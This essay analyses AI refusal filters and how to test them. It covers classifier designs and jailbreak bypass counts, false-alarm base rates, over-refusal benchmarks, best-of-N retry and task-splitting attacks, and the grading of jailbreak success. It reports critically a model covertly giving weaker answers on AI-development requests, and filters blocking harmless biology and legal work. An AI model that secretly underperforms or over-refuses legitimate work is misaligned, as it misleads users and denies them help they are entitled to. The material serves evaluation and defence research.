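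The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads the answer in the context of the request. This cost 50% more to run, so they put a cheaper classifier in front of it to screen everything and pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final system, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the activations of the model it protects. The model has already computed these, so the probe costs almost nothing. If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

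$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Training the probe was awkward because each exchange has only one label, although a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the error at position $t$ the weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Positions with low scores hardly count, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless. A confident false alarm gets a large weight and a heavy penalty. The averaging keeps a single odd word from stopping an answer.

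The table compares the four designs. Cost is relative to the older pair of classifiers. A serious bypass is an attack that got answers at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's to more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Relative cost | Serious bypasses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
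| One classifier reading both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which exaggerates the improvement. The 0.38% came from a different filter. When they rebuilt the older design to compare it with the final system, it refused only 0.073%. The final system refused about a third less than that, and slightly more than the two designs in between.

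The evidence for greater robustness is also thin because the counts are so small. If the first and last designs were equally easy to break, a split at least this favourable to the last one would occur about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but experts using automated tools outside the bounty programme found some for the version with two classifiers in sequence. The clearest gain is that the filter needs less computation, which makes it practical for every conversation.

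### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

As with image matching and stateful monitors, even an accurate filter makes most of its blocks by mistake when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. It stops 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the filter's precision is

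$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)} \approx \frac{95}{95+5{,}000}\approx 1.9\%.$$

Lowering the threshold usually makes this worse. If the developer raises recall to 99% and the false-alarm rate doubles to 1%, the filter stops four more harmful requests and about 5,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,250 harmless requests for each extra harmful one. The false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.01% for half of the filter's blocks to be correct at the original recall.

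Anthropic's final system, which refused 0.05% of traffic, would block 500 out of a million requests. If only 100 of the million were harmful, at least 400 of the blocked requests would be harmless. The real number of harmful requests is hard to establish because those that get past the filter look like ordinary traffic.

Whether 5,000 wrongful blocks are too many depends on how much harm the 95 correct blocks prevent. A service might accept that many wrongful blocks to keep people from getting help with a biological weapon, but not to stop 95 fake restaurant reviews.

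### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 behind filters that it had deliberately set to block many harmless requests. Only a small group of trusted organisations could use the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed certain requests to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8. These requests were about computer security, biology, chemistry and copying Fable 5's abilities.

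Anthropic explains the safety margin partly as protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks work only for a narrow kind of request, and a minor jailbreak may get an answer to a request in the margin but not to a dangerous one. In the invented example, the margin comes from setting the threshold well below the typical harmful score, so a new wording has to lower the score a great deal before a harmful request gets through.

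Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because its tests showed that the model could give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. The alternative was to withhold the model from everyone, including programmers and writers, for weeks or months while it improved the filter.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered a downgrade to the weaker model, although the question worked normally soon afterwards. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's own figure that the fallback occurs in under 5% of sessions. That can't be compared directly with the earlier system's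 0.05%, because a session may contain many requests and the Fable filters cover more subjects.

The strongest complaints were about a different restriction, under which Fable 5 deliberately gave weaker answers to requests about developing advanced AI models and did not tell the user. Anthropic had estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Researchers objected that they could no longer tell whether a poor answer was the model's best attempt. Within about a day the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

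On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's security safeguards. Anthropic suspended the models for all users and restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier. The company says the classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

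Anthropic's account suggests that the extra blocking added little safety. In its tests, weaker models such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report, so the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. The company had an interest in playing down the incident, but if its account is right, programmers had more harmless requests blocked mainly because the bypass had worried the government.

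In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's list of rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the new classifier sent biology requests to the weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, about 85% less often. So most of the biology requests the launch filter blocked were ones that Anthropic later decided Fable 5 could answer. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm, but its announcement gives no detection rate for either filter.

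People could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and most school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

Anthropic tightened its computer security filters again for Fable 5.1, choosing a wider safety margin because the model was more capable. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5.

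Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026. The pause will last until Anthropic has better systems for flagging harmful use, according to Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). In June, by contrast, the company had released a model behind a very wide filter so that it would not have to wait.

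A second delay announced the same day had other reasons. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and protect the model from theft (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them.

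### Over-refusal in 2026

Researchers measure over-refusal with collections of harmless prompts that look harmful. Jordan sent several of these to six commercial models in August 2026. The table shows the lowest and highest share of prompts that any of the models refused in its own words, and the share that Claude Opus 5's separate filter blocked.

| Collection | Prompts | Refused by the models | Blocked by the filter on Opus 5 |
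|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4–2.8% | 1.2% |
| OKTest | 300 | 0.3–1.7% | 0.0% |
| PHTest, harmless part | 2,027 | 1.5–5.7% | 3.3% |
| EVOREFUSE | 582 | 2.2–11.9% | 10.1% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2–32.8% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2–45.2% | 13.0% |

The older collections are now so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. XSTest includes questions such as how to kill a computer process, which current models rarely confuse with violence. A refusal rate of 0.4% on XSTest means the model refused one prompt out of 250. A developer could report only its XSTest score and claim to have solved over-refusal, even if its model refused nearly half the prompts in FalseReject, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

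Tests that count only the model's own refusals can also miss much of the over-refusal. Opus 5 itself declined a smaller share of OR-Bench-Hard than any other model, but with the filter's blocks included, users would have been refused 23.6% of the time. On FalseReject, the total was 28.7%, although the model itself declined only 15.7%. Even if a developer retrained Opus 5 so that it never refused a harmless prompt, most of the over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard would remain.

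None of these figures measures how often ordinary people get refused. The researchers who built each collection chose prompts because they were likely to cause refusals, and decided for themselves what counted as harmless. Some of the prompts are probably borderline enough that a careful person would also hesitate to answer them.

### Who bears the cost

False alarms mainly affect people who ask about subjects similar to the forbidden ones. Suppose 2% of the harmless requests in the million were about biology, and all 5,000 false alarms were among them. The filter would then block one in four harmless biology questions, even though its overall false-alarm rate was only 0.5%.

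Anthropic's research shows that refusals are somewhat concentrated in scientific topics. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for chemistry questions than for general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and their other classifiers to refuse the same share of ordinary chats, yet the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Two filters with the same average refusal rate can therefore block a chemist's harmless requests at quite different rates.

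Biologists also have the problem that useful and dangerous work can look alike to outsiders. Making a live vaccine means growing the germ it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. An attacker may be able to copy any wording a researcher uses for such a request, which would leave the researcher no way to satisfy a filter that checks only the wording.

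Lawyers and court staff who work on criminal cases also have to handle descriptions of violence and abuse. Many need to keep the files confidential, so they may use a small model on their own computer, where any refusal comes from the model itself. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested four such models on 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. Adding an opening sentence in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel at a supreme court raised refusal rates by a factor of 2 to 20 in most cases, even though users are commonly advised to state their role to get better answers. Only Qwen 3, which hardly ever refused, showed no significant change.

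The effect also depended on the language. With the supreme-court introduction, the share of prompts that the Swiss model Apertus refused rose from 1.6% to 25.0% in French, but only from 2.0% to 3.8% in German. The researchers checked some of the German answers by hand and confirmed that the model had complied.

They then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss criminal judgments. In English, Llama 3.1 refused 18.8% of the paragraphs without the introduction and 69.0% with it. Apertus also refused more with the introduction, mostly in French. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused fewer than 1% either way, so the problem is serious only for some models. A court could avoid most of these refusals by testing several models on its own documents before choosing one.

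### Ways to reduce the cost

Sending a flagged request to a weaker model does less damage than refusing it. Someone with a question about protein probably won't notice the switch, since the weaker model, Opus 5, can answer it well. A drug researcher will notice, because the filter is most likely to divert the work that most needs the stronger model.

The model could also give part of the help itself. Jordan's rewriting experiment suggests that a model about to refuse a request for instructions could often offer an explanation instead. This is riskier when someone is collecting pieces of a larger task, because a partial answer may be the piece they still need. The reaction to Fable 5's hidden restriction also shows that users need to know when an answer is incomplete. Otherwise they may rely on it instead of looking elsewhere.

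Telling people why the system refused helps them correct a misunderstanding or ask for a review, but it also helps attackers learn which requests it blocks. Sharma and colleagues told their testers which answers had counted as successes and let most of them try again. That is more feedback than a real attacker would normally get, yet no tester got the system to answer all ten questions. However, this version refused 44% of traffic, and a narrower filter might not have withstood testers with the same feedback.

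Asking users to explain themselves is less promising. The legal study shows that a true statement about someone's job can increase refusals, while Cisco Talos found criminals getting help by falsely claiming to own the equipment they were attacking. A model can't check either claim. Trusted access is the most direct remedy for researchers whose requests look dangerous. Anthropic, through its Life Sciences Verification Program, gives professionals in the field access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

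Developers have to build verification before they need it. The June export controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so everyone lost access.

Another remedy is to check a request more carefully before refusing it. Anthropic's two-step filter does this by using more computing power on the exchanges its probe flags. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system refused only 0.05% of all exchanges. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have blocked about a hundred times as many.

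Developers can encourage the same habit in the model. Besides removing the stock apologies from their training examples, Kim and Kim tried moving them to the end, after the reasons. Llama 3.1 8B then answered 60% of the harmless XSTest prompts instead of 39%, and its compliance with harmful requests hardly changed. The model answered 80% of the XSTest prompts when the reasons named the requested action, compared with 66% when they referred vaguely to "such a request", though it also complied slightly more often with harmful requests.

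Those experiments used small models and few safety examples, so the gains may be smaller in a model with more thorough training. Written reasoning also doesn't always make a filter better. Sharma and colleagues' trained classifiers resisted more jailbreaks, refused less real traffic and cost less to run than a larger model they had instructed to reason step by step about each exchange.

### Whether consistency always means more over-refusal

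Lowering a classifier's threshold can only add refusals, both of variants of a forbidden request and of harmless requests that resemble them. Anthropic made this tradeoff with Fable 5 in June and said openly that harmless users would have requests refused as a result.

A better classifier can catch more harmful requests while blocking fewer harmless ones, as training on extra rewordings did. Reading the request and the answer together probably did so too, since that design had fewer refusals and a lower rate of serious bypasses than the older one, although the difference in bypasses could be due to chance.

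Jordan's results for whole models show a similar pattern. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro both refused 97.4% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, but GPT-5 mini refused 36.7% of the harmless prompts in FalseReject, compared with 27.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash refused 94.9% of the harmful requests and 15.2% of the harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 97.8% of the harmful requests, about three points more than Flash, but three times as many of the harmless ones. These tests used one version of each request, so they do not show whether the models that refused fewer harmless prompts would refuse reworded harmful requests as reliably as the others.

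Better training cannot help a model tell apart identical requests, such as when a vaccine researcher and an attacker ask the same question about growing a virus. The developer can refuse both, answer both, or find out more about who is asking.

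## How to measure consistency

An average refusal rate can hide large differences in how well refusals hold, because it doesn't account for which variants belong to the same request. Suppose a test has ten forbidden requests, each in ten variants, and two models each refuse 90 of the 100 prompts. Model X refuses every variant of nine requests and answers every variant of the tenth, while model Y answers one variant of every request.

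Someone who tries all ten variants of one of these requests will fail with Model X in nine cases out of ten, but will always succeed with Model Y. The models also need different fixes, because Model X has a gap in one subject and Model Y is sensitive to wording in all of them.

Two other measures separate the models. One is the share of requests refused in all their variants. The other is the share of variant pairs with different outcomes. If a request has $m$ variants and the model refuses $r$ of them, that share is

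$$\frac{r(m-r)}{m(m-1)/2}.$$

Each of Model Y's requests has $9 \times 1 = 9$ such pairs out of 45.

| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average refusal rate | 90% | 90% |
| Requests refused in all ten variants | 90% | 0% |
| Variant pairs with different outcomes | 0% | 20% |

A tester needs all three figures. A model that answered every request would also have no pairs with different outcomes, and Model X scored perfectly on that measure despite failing completely on one request.

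Real models fall between these extremes. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o refused an average of 89.4% of prompts across the five versions of each request. If each failure had fallen on a different request, as with Model Y, 53% of the requests would have received a mixture of refusals and answers. The actual share was between 15% and 18% for the two GPT models, and 38.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

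Testing more versions of a request also reveals more failures. On average, testing one version found only 53% of the requests that got an unsafe answer in at least one of the five, and testing three found 85%. Three of the four rewritten versions relied on the same translation software, so a more varied set would probably have exposed more failures.

### Retries

A user can also send the same text again. If each attempt has a 2% chance of getting the help and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

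$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 64\%.$$

But the 2% is usually an average over many requests, some of which are much easier to get answered than others. Suppose a model always answers 2% of the forbidden requests and never answers the rest. The average is still 2%, but 50 attempts at a request are no more likely to succeed than one, because they either all succeed or all fail.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the cases in between. They give each request its own chance of success and assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The average chance is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The share of requests that get through at least once in $N$ attempts is

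$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)},$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. The table applies this to four invented models, all with an average of 2% at the first attempt.

| How the chance varies between requests | Share that gets through in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| The same 2% for every request | 64% |
| Moderate variation ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=49$) | 51% |
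| Strong variation ($\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=4.9$) | 22% |
| Certain success for 2% of requests, none for the rest | 2% |

In the third row, about three in five requests have a chance below one in a thousand, and a few have a high chance. When $N$ is large, the share of requests still refused shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. Making ten times as many attempts leaves 79% of that share if $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 10% if $\alpha$ is 1.

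Rankings based on single attempts can reverse when more attempts are allowed. In a test on GPT-4.1 mini, one jailbreak method had a lower success rate than another at the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. Testers can find this out without making thousands of attempts. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rates after 1,000. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points according to their abstract, or 1.25 according to their introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Their formula assumes that attempts at the same request are independent, so it may underestimate the success rate of someone who learns from each refusal.

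### ParaGuard

Anonto and colleagues built the ParaGuard collection to test whether models refuse one wording of a harmless request but answer another. They drew 2,000 seed prompts from three collections of harmless prompts that look risky, and generated five paraphrases of each. Automatic checks kept a paraphrase only if its similarity to the seed was at least 0.60 and its character overlap with the seed was at most 0.90, which excludes trivial edits. Its combined score from three classifiers for toxic, hateful and unsafe text also had to be between 0.30 and 0.70. They tested models on 10,724 prompts, including the seeds.

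The researchers sent every prompt to nine models. For each refused prompt $r$, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered. They then compared $r$ with each answered prompt $a$ in three ways:

- Token drift, $D$, is the average distance between the model's lists of numbers for corresponding tokens in the two prompts.
- Probability shift, $P$, is the average difference between the probabilities that the model gives to those tokens.
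- Perplexity contrast, $U$, is the difference in how improbable the two prompts are as text according to the model, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The confusion score for the pair is a weighted sum,

$$C(a,r)=0.4\,D+0.1\,P+0.5\,U,$$

and the Confusion Index of the refused prompt is its average score over the set $N(r)$ of five neighbours:

$$\mathrm{CI}(r)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{a\in N(r)}C(a,r).$$

A model's overall Confusion Index is the mean over its set $R$ of refused prompts. Its Confusion Rate is the share of those prompts with an index of at least 0.75:

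$$\mathrm{CI}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\mathrm{CI}(r),\qquad \mathrm{CR}=\frac{\left|\{r\in R:\mathrm{CI}(r)\ge 0.75\}\right|}{|R|}.$$

Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the same values,

$$\mathrm{CD}=\operatorname{sd}\{\mathrm{CI}(r):r\in R\}.$$

Despite its name, it describes how much the index varies between refused prompts, not how severe the confusion is.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
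|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.13% | 0.028 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.92% | 0.029 |
| o3 | 8.15% | 0.743 | 29.70% | 0.030 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.29% | 0.754 | 41.30% | 0.031 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.81% | 0.715 | 20.70% | 0.040 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.40% | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.88% | 0.038 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.81% | 0.695 | 6.10% | 0.033 |
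| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.90% | 0.683 | 2.45% | 0.035 |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of harmless prompts, but their Confusion Rates differed by a factor of about 100. Anonto and colleagues conclude that two models can refuse equally often while one has a much less stable refusal boundary than the other.

The general point is right, as Models X and Y show, but the size of this gap depends heavily on the threshold. The two models' average indexes differ by only 0.067, and the threshold of 0.75 lies just above Mistral's average and far above Qwen's. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, most refusals by both models would score above a threshold of 0.65, and hardly any would score above 0.85.

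It is also unclear what a high index means. All three signals grow as the model processes the two prompts more differently, so a model could get a high index for refusing a prompt unlike anything it had answered, which would not be a contradiction. This can happen because the five neighbours can be paraphrases of other seeds, and the search sets no minimum similarity. The signals also require access to the model's internals, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers obtained the signals for OpenAI's closed models. Measuring the share of seeds with mixed outcomes would require only the replies, and the result would be easier to interpret.

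One result for Mistral 7B shows the risk of reading too much into these scores. The Confusion Rate was 59.4% (19 of 32) for refused prompts that looked low-risk and stayed close to the seed's wording, and 27.8% (5 of 18) for refused prompts that looked risky and had been reworded more heavily. The researchers take this to mean that refusals near risky wording are more coherent. But the samples are small, and heavily reworded prompts that looked low-risk had almost the same rate as the risky ones, 27.3%, so the difference seems to depend on the amount of rewording rather than the risk.

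ParaGuard counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "sorry", "cannot" or "not allowed". A restaurant review with the line "I cannot recommend the risotto highly enough" would count as a refusal. If 2% of ordinary answers contained such a phrase, they would make up more than 200 of Mistral 7B's 499 apparent refusals.

The similarity threshold of 0.60 is loose, and the tests are limited in what they cover. The newest models tested date from 2025, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. All the prompts are meant to be harmless, so the results don't show whether models keep refusing harmful requests. Some prompts may not be fully harmless, because the classifier check excluded those that looked clearly safe.

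### Building the variant set

Before the test, someone should check that each variant keeps the aim of the original request. People should read at least a sample. If a model checks the rest, that model should not also grade the answers, because it could misread an indirect request both times. The tester should also fix the wording in advance and send the same texts to every model. If each model wrote its own variants, the results would mix its willingness to rewrite a harmful request with its willingness to carry it out.

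Each harmful request needs a harmless counterpart that is as similar to it as possible. Zhou and colleagues took their harmless prompts from a different collection on different topics, so they could not directly compare how rewording affects harmful and harmless requests. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs that share a topic and differ only in what the user wants done.

The twin must not be too obviously harmless. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes adding 200 matched pairs to an existing set of 100. The researchers avoided harmless prompts that openly asked about protection, because models almost never refused them. Models refused about 18% to 20% of the ambiguous, educational or narrative prompts that shared sensitive words with the harmful ones. For the fake restaurant review, a question about how websites detect fake reviews would be a poor twin. A request to polish a review of last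 night's dinner is much better, because the right response depends on whether the customer was there.

Each harmful request should have a harmless twin that goes through the same rewordings and translations. The pair passes only if the model refuses every harmful variant and answers every harmless one, so a model that refuses everything fails.

Testing every combination of wording, language and context soon becomes impractical. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied false refusals with nine wordings and 15 personas for the model to adopt, such as a person of a particular religion. That makes 135 combinations per text, so they drew ten at random for each, balancing wordings and personas across the whole test.

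The study tested 16 older open models on three labelling tasks. When the models were given personas, false refusals averaged 1.4% for judging whether one sentence followed from another and 14.7% for rating how offensive a text was. On the offensiveness task, individual models ranged from zero to 87.4%. The choice of task and model mattered more than the persona, particularly in the newer models. A tester with a limited budget should therefore cover more subjects before adding many more wordings of the same few requests. However, these rates also come from counting responses that matched stock refusal phrases.

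### Grading the help given

Stock phrases have become a poor sign of refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those released by early 2026 did so in 0% to 4%. A search for "cannot" would still catch many refusals, because 90% of those in the study stated the refusal directly. But models sometimes announce a refusal and then give the help anyway, or seem to agree and then deliver something else. When Zhou and colleagues ran a phrase detector on the answers to their harmful requests, it missed most of the unsafe ones.

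A grader should judge what the answer gives the user, because an answer that doesn't refuse may still give no harmful help. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models grade the same 900 answers as refusal, evasion, help or gibberish. Across the eight models, the share graded as anything but a refusal ranged from 38.4% to 61.4%, while the share graded as help ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%.

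On a second set of 900 answers, Llama 3.1 8B labelled none as harmful help, while the reference grader labelled 128 that way. The two still agreed on 78.0% of the answers, but a program that called every answer a refusal would have agreed with the reference grader on 71.6%. The small graders mostly classed harmful answers as evasion, especially when the answers were presented as fiction or history. A tester can spot this without human labels by counting how often each grader used each category.

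Even without the three small graders, the highest share of answers that a grader marked as help was 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest, depending on the set of answers. Bin Safi therefore recommends publishing the exact grading instructions, the count for every category, and the rates of both help and non-refusal. The instructions have to specify how to grade cases such as a reply that explains how to protect card data when the user asked how to steal it. Counting such replies as evasions instead of refusals raised one grader's non-refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points, although they contained no harmful help.

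Graders can also mark harmless answers as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 answers that one automated judge had marked harmful, and people agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for agreement and disagreement.) On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges were right only slightly more often than chance. These results don't show how well judges perform in general, because the study left out every answer that the first judge had marked safe, including plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Adding more judges helped little with the answers that were included, because the judges often made the same mistakes.

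False positives do the most damage in tests with many retries. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe replies as harmful, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 attempts is

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39\%,$$

even if the model never gives any harmful help. In one comparison, the attack that seemed most successful relied on generating many answers, and it came last after the researchers corrected for the judge's errors. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first, and multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision. Having people read the flagged answers would be better still when there are few enough.

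Dividing the judgement into smaller questions also seems to help. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six grading methods with human labels on two sets of answers. The best method, JADES, breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. A method that gives a single overall verdict matched 85.5% of the labels on the second set, but people agreed with only 64.7% of the successes it reported. The makers of JADES also created the first set, which could favour their method, though it did best on the second set as well.

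Both sets are only in English, and judges often do worse in other languages, so a tester needs human labels in every language of the variant set. Zhou and colleagues checked 185 replies this way and found a kappa of 0.92 for English and 0.82 for Chinese, but they used only one annotator. A tester can also add misleading cases to the validation set. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes adding refusal phrases to harmful answers and counting how often safety classifiers changed their label to harmless. The experiment used neutral sentences as a control, to check whether any added text had the same effect.

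### Repeats and error bars

The number of samples needed depends on the temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single reply matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one sample per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

Taking the majority verdict over repeated samples shows what a model usually does, but not whether a refusal holds. A model that refuses four times out of five would pass, even though it gives the help the fifth time. The tester should instead report how often each variant failed. Rare failures take many samples to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 2% of attempts, the tester has to send the same text 149 times.

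Random grading errors affect measures of consistency much more than they affect averages. Bin Safi had the reference grader label the first 900 answers three times, and its labels differed for 12.1% of them. The overall share of harmful help moved by only 0.4 percentage points, because errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. They don't cancel when a tester counts mixed outcomes. If a grader gets 3% of its labels wrong at random, a model that refuses all ten variants of every request will appear to give mixed responses to

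$$1-0.97^{10}\approx 26\%$$

of the requests. A tester can estimate this effect by grading the same answers twice and can have a person check every request that seems mixed.

The error bars should reflect the number of requests, not the number of prompts. With $n$ requests of $m$ variants each and an average refusal rate $p$, the standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{nm}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]},$$

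where $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes for variants of the same request. Treating the 100 prompts in the opening example as independent gives a standard error of 3 percentage points. For Model X, though, the variants of each request always share the same outcome, so $\rho$ is 1 and the standard error is 9.5 points. Its 90% rests on ten observations, and a different choice of requests could easily have produced 80% or 100%.

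A bootstrap avoids the need to estimate $\rho$. The tester draws requests at random with replacement, keeps all the variants and repeats of each one together, recalculates every measure, and does this several thousand times. The spread of the results gives the error bars. Zhou and colleagues did this 5,000 times for the gap between the share of requests that got an unsafe answer in any version and the share that got one in the worst single version. Their estimates of the gap, from 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points across five models, are more informative than the result they stress, which is that the interval was above zero for every model. That result means little because the gap can never be negative. A bootstrap over requests also can't show how the results would change with a different set of rewordings.

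### Scoring a split-up task

Fragmentation needs a different score, because each answer can be harmless on its own. The tester should put the answers together as the attacker would and grade the completed task. Sub-questions like those in JADES work well for this. If part $i$ of the task has weight $w_i$ and the combined answers supply a share $g_i$ of it, the score is

$$G=\frac{\sum_i w_i g_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

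For the fake restaurant review, the invented account of the evening might have a weight of 3, and the description of a dish and the friendly line about the waiters a weight of 1 each. If the model writes everything except the line about the waiters, $G$ is $4/5 = 0.8$. A tester who counted the task as refused because the model declined one piece would record a success for the defence, even though the person has nearly the whole review and can easily write the missing line.

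If the task produces something that either works or doesn't, such as a program, running it is more reliable than asking a judge. The tester should also subtract what a weak model without refusals can achieve alone, so that the score measures how much the tested model adds to misuse. A model that refuses a piece of a task split one way may answer every piece when the task is split another way. The variant set should therefore include different splits as well as paraphrases and translations. When calculating error bars, the tester should count each task once, however many pieces it has.

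## What standard of consistency is reasonable

A developer can measure how often its refusals fail and still not know what failure rate it should accept. Legislators, judges and regulators have already had to set a similar standard for platforms, by deciding how much a copied picture or post can differ from the original before the platform no longer has to catch it.

### What the law requires for images

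US Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) sets a narrow rule. When someone reports an intimate picture published without their consent, including a realistic fake, the platform has 48 hours to remove it and to make reasonable efforts to remove any "known identical copies". The rule took effect on 19 May 2026. The US Federal Trade Commission enforces it, with penalties of $53,088 per violation. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that sending warning letters was one of the agency's first steps.

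The kind of matching a platform needs depends on what "identical" means. If it means the same file, a cryptographic hash is enough, but anyone can get around the rule by trimming the picture. If it means a picture that looks the same to a viewer, the platform needs a perceptual hash. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists the duty to make reasonable efforts among the points still uncertain. The Act also does not require platforms to keep removed pictures from reappearing. The FTC only suggests that they consider hashing for this purpose, so a victim may have to report a later upload again.

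This law gives platforms a reason to remove too much. They are not liable for removing a lawful picture in good faith, and the removal procedure gives the person who posted it no appeal.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-18/18 Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019) concerned a Green politician's request that Facebook remove a comment Austrian courts had found defamatory of her, along with anything equivalent to it. EU law forbids making platforms monitor everything they store. The Court held that a national court may still order a platform to remove identical posts. It may also order the removal of equivalent posts if the message is essentially unchanged, the post contains the elements the order specifies, and the differences in wording do not require the platform to make its own assessment of the content.

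Suppose a court finds it defamatory to say that a named chef knowingly served spoiled fish, and its order lists the elements of the claim as the chef's name, the spoiled fish and his knowledge that it was spoiled. "He knew the fish was off and served it anyway" would be equivalent, and software could plausibly find it. "Ask him how old the fish is" may convey the same thing to local readers, but the order could not cover it because somebody would have to judge what it meant.

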